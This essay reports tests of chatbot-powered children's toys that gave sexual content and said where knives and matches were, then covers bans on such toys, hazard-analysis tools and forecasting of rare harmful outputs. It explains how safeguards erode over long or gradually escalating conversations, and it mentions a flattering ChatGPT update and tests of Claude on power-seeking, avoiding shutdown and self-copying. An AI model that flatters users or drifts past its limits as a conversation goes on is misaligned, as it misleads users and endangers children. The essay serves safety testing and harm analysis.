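Older talking toys worked from a script. PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes Mattel's 2015 Hello Barbie, which sent a child's words to a server that picked the best reply from thousands of prewritten lines. Mattel's staff could read every line before the doll went on sale.

In a newer toy, speech-recognition software turns what the child says into text. The toy's software adds standing instructions, such as the child's age, and sends everything over the internet to a language model, which usually belongs to another company. A filter may check the question, the answer or both. A synthetic voice then reads the answer aloud. Nobody can read all the possible answers in advance, because even if a child had only ten things to say at each turn, there would be ten billion different ten-turn conversations.

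The companies that supply these parts can test them separately, but mostly for other uses. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that nobody under 13 may use its models. When asked about toys, it cited its usage policies, which require the companies that build on its models to "keep minors safe". It also offers tools for detecting harmful content, though it was unclear whether toy companies had to use them. In *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, da Costa describes a March 2026 report in which PIRG said that more than 20 toys ran on ChatGPT and that major AI companies gave toy developers access in return for an email address and a credit card. PIRG's researchers built chatbots for a teddy bear in 15 minutes.

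That leaves the toy company to test the whole product, often with a model it didn't build. Some faults appear only at that stage. Miko 3, a $199 robot for ages five to ten, starts listening when a child says "Hey Miko". Its speech recogniser sometimes transcribed this as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot described a dance move in the game, which was a reasonable answer to the misheard words. This happened to several researchers, even with the child's age set to five.

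### What the outside tests found

PIRG bought four toys in 2025 but could fully test only three because the fourth, Robot MINI, couldn't stay connected to the internet. Researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects and mature topics, first in brief exchanges and then in longer ones.

| Toy | Dangerous objects it helped to find | Mature topics, brief exchanges | Mature topics, 10 minutes to an hour |
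|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket) | Plastic bags | Usually changed the subject | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 | Plastic bags, matches | Usually referred the child to an adult | Remembered a few prompts at most |
| Kumma | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject | Explicit sexual content |

The toys didn't always give the same answer twice, so Murray and colleagues present these results as a sample. They also mention a New York Times article in which someone got another Curio toy to say where to find knives and guns, though only by pressing it harder.

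In 2026 PIRG tested seven toys. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as conversations continued. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the $120 panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. PIRG had found the bunny giving explicit answers the year before, and Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review". The Kumma toy now cut off inappropriate conversations, including long ones.

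NBC News tested three of Amazon's top-ranking AI toys the same month. Contixo's Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised for "safe roleplay" from age three, described historical atrocities, including sexual violence, in graphic detail (Tangermann, *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, 2026). Of the other two, the Smile Leizi AI Companion often switched from English to Mandarin for no reason, and Fitkol's B.B. Hue, a rabbit sold as an educational tool, misspelled "apple" (TechSpot, *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses*, 2026).

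### Why safeguards weaken

A language model keeps no memory of its own from one reply to the next, so each time the child speaks, the toy's software sends it the standing instructions and some or all of the conversation so far. If the software sends the whole conversation, the instructions are 300 words long, and each exchange adds 60 words, then the instructions make up 83% of the text after one exchange and less than 8% after 60. Their influence on the reply doesn't depend only on their share of the text, but a longer conversation adds more text that can outweigh them.

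The conversation also includes the model's own earlier answers, and models tend to continue with similar ones. After Kumma gave tips on kissing, a more adult question was a smaller step than it would have been at the start. Murray and colleagues cite research finding that safeguards often fail when a user approaches a forbidden topic gradually.

A filter that checks one message at a time can also miss requests that are harmful only in context. If a child and a toy have been talking about knives, "Is it in the high cupboard?" is a request for help finding one, but the sentence on its own contains nothing for the filter to block.

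Miko 3 largely avoided this weakening because it retained almost nothing from earlier in a conversation. When a researcher told the robot that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what it was, it couldn't answer. Single questions were therefore a fair test, since the robot treated nearly every question as the first. Retaining so little probably makes it a duller companion, though, and it has a "Let's Chat" mode that retains a few prompts.

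PIRG's results don't show how much of the change in Kumma's behavior came from conversation length alone. In the most explicit conversation, the researcher also raised several sexual topics and kept asking about them. A tester could separate the two effects by asking the same question after 0, 10, 30 and 60 harmless exchanges.

If length does matter, a test made up of single questions can be badly misleading. Suppose the chance of an unsafe reply is 1 in 10,000 at the first exchange and grows by 10% with each exchange after that. By the 60th it is about 1 in 36. With pₜ as the chance at exchange t, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in an hour-long conversation of 60 exchanges is

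1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₆₀) ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

A tester who asks 600 single questions, restarting the toy each time, has a 6% chance of getting an unsafe reply. If the tester splits the same 600 questions across ten hour-long conversations, the chance is 95%. These figures assume an invented rate at which unsafe replies become more likely as a conversation goes on, but the two tests take about the same amount of work whatever the rate.

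### Whether the makers could have known

In CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), the toy company Curio describes a two-year trial with about 2,000 families, which it used to develop several layers of safeguards. Bondu, another toy company, says that thousands of families tried its toy over 18 months and that it received no reports of unsafe or inappropriate behaviour. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered Curio's Grem, Bondu's toy and Miko 3, and rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable", partly because of concerns about privacy and the attachments children might form.

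Bondu's clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the company learns of a problem only if a parent overhears it and reports it. Suppose 3,000 families used the toy and none reported a problem. By the rule of three, the share of families who would report one could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If parents notice and report only one incident in 50, up to 5% of families could have had an incident.

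The makers' best defence is that adults steered the worst conversations. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to phrase the same questions as they did, so their tests show that the toys could give explicit answers, not that children often heard them. But a four-year-old might ask where the matches are, much as a ten-year-old asked Alexa for a challenge. The researchers essentially repeated questions with slightly different wording, and Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, writes that young children often do the same.

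The makers could have found most of these faults before release. PIRG needed only conversations of an hour or less, and checking whether an educational rabbit can spell "apple" takes even less time. Other toys did better in 2025, which suggests that Kumma's failures were avoidable.

The effects of growing up with such a toy are much harder to predict. When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, it replied that it would be "very sad". A tester can record that answer in a minute, but not how hearing it every day for two years affects a child. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on AI toys, says the long-term effects may not be fully known until the first children raised with AI companions have grown up.

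### A toy that changes after sale

Even a thorough test covers a toy only as it is at the time, and the model behind it can change. Kumma ran on GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose a different model on a website. OpenAI had itself withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o from ChatGPT that April. When PIRG switched the bear to a model from the French company Mistral, the bear gave an especially detailed, step-by-step account of how to light a match. A maker that had tested only the default model would have missed this.

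Kumma later changed for all users, which made PIRG's results out of date within about a month. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* came out in November, and a day later OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. By December it was on sale again and, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, PIRG found that it no longer taught children how to light matches or discussed the sexual practices it had described before. Pendley notes that by the 2026 tests it had also become less clear which model the bear used.

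These changes made Kumma safer, but a later update could just as easily make a safe toy less safe without the family noticing. Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's safety online, argues that a toy company should check new software just as it would be expected to check new stuffing in a teddy bear. She wants a new safety evaluation whenever a maker switches models, adds conversational abilities or changes a filter. By the illustrative figures above, only ten hours of conversation after each update would be enough to catch a fault like Kumma's. But a toy company can only retest after changes it knows about, so the model's supplier would have to announce its updates.

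Makers' assurances are no substitute for such tests. FoloToy and Alilo each promised or carried out a review after PIRG's 2025 findings, but a year later only FoloToy's bear had improved enough to pass. Miko's chief executive told NewsNation, in *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, that the company was always expanding its internal testing and strengthening its filters, which may be true but is something parents cannot check.

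### Retailers and lawmakers

Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the Pixie-Paw after NBC contacted them, and Amazon later removed it too. Smile withdrew some of its toys voluntarily, while Contixo and Fitkol did not respond to NBC. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent tests showed them to be safe. They had counted more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site, many promoted for three-year-olds but with age settings of 16 to 18.

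Amazon first replied that it required sellers to obey the law. By 3 December it had removed most AI toys and begun to require approval before a company could list one. TechSpot reports that an approved toy must filter what it says, have parental controls, and let parents see and delete any data it has stored about their child. Amazon applies similar screening to life jackets and car tyres, for which it may ask for extra insurance or for outside or repeated testing.

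The new rule would do little if Amazon only checked that a toy had a filter, because the panda and the bunny both had filters that worked until the conversation grew long. To catch such toys, Amazon would have to require long test conversations, repeated after updates.

On 10 September, the governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 867* (2026), which prohibits companies from making or selling toys that contain a companion chatbot. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, describes the bill as a four-year moratorium covering toys for children under 16. The ban runs from 1 January 2027 (toynews-online.biz, *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?*, 2026) to 1 January 2031 (CalMatters, *SB 867*, 2026).

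New York followed in November with a five-year ban on making, distributing and selling such toys. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) reports penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The law takes effect 90 days after the governor signed it, so it does not cover that year's Christmas sales.

The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argued in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the ban discourages companies from making the toys safer because it applies regardless of their safety measures. Kumma's improvement gives this objection some support, since California will ban the repaired bear along with the panda. But Alilo's toy failed again after a promised review, and until there is an agreed test for long conversations, regulators can't easily tell whether a repair is adequate.

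The ban's wording may also affect how toys are designed. CalMatters' summary defines a companion chatbot as one that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, so a toy that kept no memory of earlier questions might fall outside the ban. That would give makers a reason to leave out memory, which would also remove one cause of weakening safeguards.

Under a second California law, chatbot developers must examine how a model could endanger children, explain what they did to remove each danger and undergo an independent audit, Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. To do this seriously, a developer has to start by listing the ways a chatbot could harm a child.

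## Hazard analysis and tools for imagining harms before release

Engineers have made lists of this kind for decades, in a process called hazard analysis. One common method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team goes through a product part by part, asks how each part could fail, and writes down the effects, likely causes and possible remedies. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to notice in time. They multiply the three scores and start with the failures that score highest.

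Suppose a team had done this for the Echo's messaging feature. One line of its table would be "software matches the wrong contact." The team might score that 8 for severity, 3 for frequency, and 2 for difficulty of noticing, because the speaker reads out the name before sending the message. The product is 48 out of a possible 1,000, so the team would probably move on. But the 2 is right only if a user has asked to send a message and is waiting to hear the name. After a false wake nobody is waiting, so that score should be closer to 10, which raises the product to about 240. The false wake would have its own line, and a team that scores each line separately can easily overlook the connection.

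FMEA is better suited to finding harms caused by broken parts than harms that occur when every part works. A team using it on a connected door lock would very likely list "motion sensor stops working", a fault that left a door unlocked in the IotSan study. The team would be much less likely to anticipate the thermostat that heated an empty flat, because the sensor, the thermostat and the vacuum cleaner all worked.

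### When no part has failed

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook*, covers interaction failures as well as broken parts. Analysts treat safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses each command using a model of the process's state. If that model is wrong, even a controller that is working perfectly can send a disastrous command.

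*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft coming in to land. Vibration from its legs unfolding in the air triggers the touchdown signal. The computer's model now wrongly shows the craft on the ground, so the computer switches off the thrusters and the craft crashes. Investigators considered this the most probable cause of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999.

STPA has four steps, which work as follows for a speaker that can send recordings.

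Analysts begin by deciding which losses to prevent and which states of the system, called hazards, could lead to them. Here the loss is that a private conversation reaches someone the household did not choose. The hazard is that a recording leaves the home without anyone requesting it. The analysts also decide what counts as part of the system, which should include the people in the room.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram with commands running one way and feedback the other. The user controls the speaker by talking to it, and the speaker controls a messaging service with send commands. The user gets feedback from the speaker's questions and indicator light, and the speaker gets feedback through its microphones. The diagram shows that the request, the name and the confirmation all reach the speaker by the same route.

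The third step is to look for situations in which each command would be unsafe. STPA provides standard prompts for this, shown here with examples for the command to send a message.

| Prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| The command is missing when someone needs it | A man who has fallen asks the speaker to message his daughter, and nothing goes out |
| The command occurs when it should not | A message goes out although nobody asked to send one |
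| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | A message goes out before the user has confirmed the name |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The speaker keeps recording after the user has finished the message |

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could occur. For example, the speaker might send a recording nobody requested because it detected both a request and a confirmation in background conversation or television audio. They then turn these scenarios into a requirement that the speaker must not send a recording until it receives a confirmation that background speech cannot supply. A tap on a phone meets this requirement. Having the user repeat the wake word would make accidents rarer but would not strictly meet it, because background speech sometimes contains something close enough to the wake word to be detected as it.

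This analysis is easy to write with hindsight because the Portland incident shows which command to examine. Before the messaging feature came out, an analyst would have had to examine all of them. If a speaker can issue 40 kinds of command, the four prompts produce 160 possibilities, and five scenarios for each would make 800. The 160 would certainly include "a message goes out although nobody asked", because the procedure applies the same four prompts to every command. An analyst would have been much less certain to think of a couple's conversation supplying the word "right". Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly because new practitioners may get stuck at this stage and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

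Still, an analyst doesn't always need the exact scenario. For the thermostat, the prompts lead to "heats the flat when nobody is home", and one obvious cause is that the sensor has detected something other than a person. That possibility is enough to justify a second check that someone is in. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), an earlier set of slides, lists flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes that analysts can find this way. Analysts can also work from a sketch of the system, whereas model checking requires a precise description for a program to search.

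STPA protects only against the losses listed at the start. If OpenAI's staff had done an STPA in early 2025 without listing "a user makes a bad decision after ChatGPT praises it", they could have completed every later step correctly and still had no reason to measure flattery.

### Tools for making the list

Several research groups have built software to help designers think of more harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lays out a grid in which each row is a stakeholder (a person or group the product could affect) and each column is a way the AI could misbehave, such as raising a false alarm. For each cell, the tool writes the start of a short scene. For a smart speaker, one might read: "Imagine you are a dinner guest. The speaker starts recording when nobody has called it. You may be harmed because..." People doing small paid tasks online then complete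 the sentence, and so does the language model GPT-3.

An engineer might well forget the dinner guest, who didn't buy the speaker and can't change its settings. But every column in the grid is for an error, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that products can also cause harm when people use them as intended. A team would have to add a column for when the product works correctly before the grid could help anyone identify the case of the cold family with the empty gas meter.

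BLIP, Farsight and RiskLens draw on problems that have already occurred. For *BLIP*, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) collected 42,405 articles about social media, virtual reality and voice assistants from four technology publications. Software selected the 2,616 that discussed undesirable consequences, including 840 about voice assistants. A language model then summarised each article on a card, and designers can browse the cards by the area of life affected, such as health or politics. The researchers checked 50 summaries and found 42 accurate.

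Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built Farsight, a tool that runs inside the program where developers write prompts, the instructions for a language model. Farsight compares the prompt with reports in the public AI Incident Database and displays the closest matches. A language model also suggests possible uses of the product, the people each use could affect and the harm it could do them. Developers can edit these suggestions in a branching diagram.

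Matching incidents by wording can be misleading, however. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) report in *RiskLens* that a search based on similar text alone matched an email marketing tool to an incident in which Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge. RiskLens instead found a case of researchers using ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, which is much closer to what could go wrong with a marketing tool.

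RiskLens does this by comparing features as well as text. Its collection contains 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. The language model GPT-4o assigns each of them a value for eight features, including the type of technology, the intended users and the way people interact with it. The relevance of an incident to a product is then

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜt + b).

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 if they don't, and t measures how similar the two descriptions are. The β values are weights learned from 40,000 examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

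A match on technology has the largest weight, 1.178, which multiplies s/(1 − s) by e^1.178, or about 3.2, where s is the score. Matches on intended users and on interaction have weights of 0.650 and 0.489, which add up to 1.139. If two incidents had descriptions equally similar to that of a talking toy, one that matched only on technology would narrowly outrank one that matched only on the toy's young users and its use of speech, though a toymaker might reasonably want the opposite order. A language model uses the five highest-ranked incidents to write scenarios for the new product and suggests precautions.

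The past cases in these tools help only if somebody has reported a similar harm. A toymaker in 2025 could have found the penny challenge among them, but they would have been less useful to Amazon in 2018 if nobody had yet written about a speaker sending a conversation to a contact. Farsight's language model can also suggest harms that nobody has reported.

### Longer lists, likelier harms and harms that happen

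Studies of these tools give fairly good evidence that people list more harms when using them. Pang and colleagues asked nine computer scientists to list undesirable consequences of the technology they worked on. They listed an average of 6.11 from memory, another 3.88 by searching online, and then another 7.00 with BLIP. Participants always used BLIP last, after about a quarter of an hour on the subject, and there was no comparison group that continued without it. This order could have helped BLIP, because they had warmed up, or hurt it, because they had used up their easiest ideas. They spent longer with BLIP than on searching, but they also listed more per minute with it (0.67 against 0.47). Some of the consequences they added with BLIP may have come straight from its cards, which is fine for making a list but doesn't show that the participants had become better at anticipating harm.

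Wang and colleagues tested whether using Farsight helps people anticipate harms later without it. They gave 42 Google employees up to ten minutes to list the harms that an email summariser could cause. The participants then worked on a different product using Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide based on existing advice, with 14 people in each group. Afterwards they listed harms for an article summariser without help. On average, the Farsight group listed 2.42 more harms than the first time and the Lite group 3.00 more, while the guide group listed 0.14 fewer. The people who used either version of Farsight had evidently learned something, but they did the last task right after the training, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

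At first, most participants started from ways the software could fail, much as in an FMEA, but afterwards more of them started from who would use it and for what. Farsight in particular led more people to consider cascading harms, including those in which one harm causes another. For example, one participant was considering a program that detects toxic language. Farsight suggested that an employer might screen job applicants with it and reject some unfairly. The participant added that this could damage the employer's efforts to diversify its workforce.

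There is much less evidence that the additional harms were more likely or more serious. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the Farsight paper, scored the harms without knowing which tool people had used. Average likelihood and severity did not change significantly, but the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With scores this inconsistent, the study could have missed a real change in the quality of the lists, for better or worse.

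Buçinca and colleagues used a less demanding standard, which was whether a description of harm made sense. They collected 4,113 descriptions from 98 online workers and GPT-3, for five uses of AI that included hiring and diagnosing disease, and classed only 7% as nonsense or as something other than a harm. This result doesn't show how many of the harms would actually occur. The workers and GPT-3 tended to describe different harms. For hiring, each alone produced about 11 kinds of harm per stakeholder, and together they produced nearly 14.

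In the same study, people described much the same kinds of harm whether a scene involved one error or repeated errors, perhaps because the wording barely changed, from "a post" to "posts" in one example. A designer who wanted to anticipate slow harms, such as a rising gas bill or the effect of weeks of flattery, would probably need to spell out the passage of time in the scene.

The evaluation of RiskLens compared the incidents it suggested with those from a text-only search. For 50 new products, GPT-4o judged which incident in each pair was more relevant, and chose the one from RiskLens in 212 of 246 pairs (86.2%). GPT-4o had also assigned the features and rated the training examples, so the ranking system had partly learned to predict GPT-4o's own judgments. An author checked 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is reassuring, although the check was not independent.

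Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with experience of AI to plan a risk assessment before and after using RiskLens. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and clarity. But they were rating their own work, and no control group revised its plans without the tool. The researchers used the participants' comments to add 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The judge then preferred RiskLens in 91.4% of pairs, but the researchers had rewritten the judge's criteria using the same comments, so the increase doesn't show that the suggestions improved by that much.

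None of the four studies measured whether the listed harms later occurred. The RiskLens evaluation included 150 products added after the training data ended, and the judge preferred RiskLens for 85.3% of them. But the judge only chose which incident looked more relevant, and nobody checked whether the products went on to cause similar harms.

Related work has the same gap. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* evaluates language models' descriptions of possible harms for qualities such as coherence and plausibility. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali asked people and a language model which harms might follow from particular biases in an AI system. They say such work is meant to explore plausible effects early, not to predict the future with certainty. That is a reasonable aim, but a company deciding whether to delay a product still needs to know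 how often the harms identified this way occur.

To test whether a tool improves predictions, researchers could have some teams list harms with it and others without it, then compare the lists two years later with the harms that had occurred. Suppose ten kinds of harm occur. If a list of 40 includes six of them, about one entry in seven is correct. A list of 400 that includes nine covers more of the harms, but only one entry in 44 is correct. The BLIP and Farsight studies counted the harms listed, a method that would score the second list ten times as high as the first. Researchers comparing lists with later events would miss harms that nobody reported, so they would count some correct predictions as wrong.

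### Why developers do not look

Before building Farsight, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts for AI products. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered potential harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did. One participant in the later study said they had never envisioned harm before.

Many participants found it hard to imagine how people unlike themselves would use a product. One noticed they had been thinking only about the United States. Others mentioned that developers had little incentive to look for harms, or that it was unpleasant to think about everything that could go wrong. Experts can also get stuck on the harms they study. In the BLIP study, a researcher who had published on social media and mental health kept listing mental health problems, even when searching online, and moved on to privacy and the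 economy only after using the cards.

Other developers doubt that anticipating harms is their job. Pang and colleagues cite interviews by Do and colleagues with 20 computer scientists, who were keen to consider the consequences of their work but used none of the existing tools for doing so. In Pang and colleagues' own second study, six researchers used BLIP to look for consequences relevant to their current projects, and found an average of 7.67 useful articles in 13 minutes. Only three said they would use it for future projects. One participant doubted whether they were the right person to think about consequences, and another, who worked on robots, did not feel qualified to deal with the robots' economic effects.

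The way developers measure progress makes this easier. A researcher in conversational AI told Pang and colleagues that with established benchmarks, people can work on a task "without having any idea of how it's used in real life". In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that it is often impractical to fix ethical problems once a company has trained and released a model. They want teams to compare the risks and benefits of several ideas before choosing one to build. A team planning a talking toy, for example, would discuss the toy having long conversations with young children before buying access to a chatbot made for adults.

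### Were the harms foreseeable?

Critics argue that many harms from products belong to known types that nobody looked for, although makers often say that nobody could have foreseen them. Pang and colleagues report that researchers, journalists and policymakers think developers could have avoided many cases if they had known about similar ones. Cases described earlier support this. A television advertisement woke people's Xbox consoles in 2014, more than two years before the San Diego broadcast, and Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022, more than two years before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update. If most developers never look for harms, their failure to foresee one is weak evidence that it was unforeseeable.

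The main reason for caution is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them that it had ended in a particular way. He asked how likely each possible ending had been, judging from the account alone. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told, even when it was false. Anyone who reads about the Portland incident and then looks at the Echo's design is in much the same position. To judge Amazon fairly, they would also have to consider all the other things that could have gone wrong with the speaker but didn't.

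Those other possibilities are numerous. Buçinca and colleagues collected an average of about 820 descriptions of possible harms for each use of AI. At one minute each, a team would need nearly 14 hours to read them. If it had time to investigate 20 and chose them at random, any particular one would have about a 2.4% chance of being included. A team would try to choose the most likely and most serious harms, but the Farsight raters hardly agreed on which those were.

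The people who might use these lists see the problem too. Buçinca and colleagues interviewed nine professionals in responsible AI. All nine found plausible harms that they thought they would have missed, and one thought that showing an executive 700 possible legal problems might be a good way to get a bigger budget. But some worried that the tool replaced the work of imagining harms with a "demanding review problem". One said that product teams needed help deciding which harms were "above the line" for action. Some of Wang and colleagues' participants felt anxious or overwhelmed after seeing so many harms that they couldn't prevent.

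Part of this dispute is over how specific a prediction must be to count as foreseeing a harm. Nobody could have predicted that a speaker in Portland would send a conversation about hardwood floors to an employee in Seattle, but it is much easier to predict that a speaker will send something nobody meant to send. That prediction is specific enough to justify requiring the user to tap a phone before the speaker sends a message. The tap would also address many other harms on the list, such as messages triggered by a television or a family argument. A team can make a long list more manageable by grouping harms by the safeguard that would prevent them, and 800 scenarios might need only a few dozen safeguards.

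By this standard, the Portland incident and ChatGPT's flattery were both foreseeable, because each was a known type of problem with a practical safeguard or test. By contrast, the long-term effect on children of growing up with a talking toy is easy to list as a hazard, but nobody yet knows what the effect is or which design would prevent it.

The hardest decisions concern harms that a team can describe but could prevent only with considerable sacrifice. To decide, the team needs an estimate of how often the harm will happen, but neither STPA nor any of these tools provides one that has been checked against later events.

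## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A team can sometimes estimate how often a language model will give a bad reply even when no test has produced one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method for doing this, developed mainly at Anthropic. The rule of three treats all passes alike, so it gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. The newer method also measures how close each pass came to being a failure.

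A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If testers ask a question 10,000 times and get three harmful answers, the question's elicitation probability, or the chance that it makes the model show the unwanted behaviour, is about 0.0003. A tester who asked it only once would almost certainly have recorded a pass.

Many harmful requests that a model refuses in a single test can succeed if they are repeated enough times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them across 10,000 sampled answers to each.

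### How small probabilities add up

Suppose customers send n inputs with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model answers each once. If the answers are independent, the aggregate risk, or the chance of at least one failure, takes the same form as the risk over an hour-long conversation with a toy:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

If every input has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and customers send 100,000 of them, the aggregate risk is

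1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

A test of 1,000 such inputs would have only a 1% chance of showing a failure.

Real inputs rarely all have the same probability of causing a failure. If 99,999 inputs each have a one in a billion chance of causing one and another input has a one in two chance, nearly all the risk comes from that one input. A maker that has tested perhaps 1,000 inputs therefore needs to know how likely the worst of 100,000 real inputs is to cause a failure.

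### Extending a straight line

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a fairly regular way as the number of inputs grows. To turn this pattern into a straight line, they convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier input. They take the ten highest scores from the test and plot them against log n, where 1 in n is the share of inputs that score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the highest score belongs at about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest at about 1 in 100. They fit a line through the ten points and extend it to the number of inputs expected after release.

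Let p be the failure probability that the riskiest 1 in n inputs meet or exceed. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000,000 when n is 100, and 1 in 10,000 when n is 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, −ln p falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in n.

| Riskiest share of inputs | −ln p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
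| 1 in 100 (from the test) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (from the test) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would very probably have seen no failures. But the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 inputs will produce a failure about once every 60 times someone sends it.

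The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. The highest values in large samples tend towards one of three distributions, and the straight line corresponds to the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues expected this pattern partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, which is a reason to try the line but doesn't prove that it will hold.

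Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how such a prediction can fail. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above it would not reveal the drop.

### How accurate the forecasts were

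To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for hazardous information on each of 19 chemical and biological subjects. They tested two versions of Claude and their base models. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests, then measured it.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast 90,000. But the average error across all the forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so those outside a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of those misses probably concerned probabilities too small to matter, since the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

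The researchers also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which they call the log-normal method. This method depends mostly on ordinary inputs and did worse, with an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, against 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may persuade a company to release something it should have held back. Even with the better method, a company that treated the forecast as a safety limit would have been wrong about a third of the time.

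Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling answers. A harmful answer can take many forms, so the team also ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each request and searched them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

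The team also gave Claude different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Anthropic highlights the average error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice, which was 0.05 for the straight line and 0.12 for the bell curve. When no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The straight line's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

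### When the real inputs are different

In all these experiments, the test inputs and the "real" inputs came from the same collection, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A company can't draw a random sample of the questions customers will ask after release.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses what happens when the sample lacks a rare kind of input. Suppose one question in 5,000 is of a kind the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of including none, while 100,000 real questions would include about 20. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from other kinds of question, and the forecast can be far too low.

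The method extends a straight line, so it can also fail when the true pattern is curved. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on real messages to ChatGPT that a public dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was about 60 times too low. But when they forecast a program's toxicity ratings, the forecast was too high, probably because the ratings have a maximum and the line continues past it.

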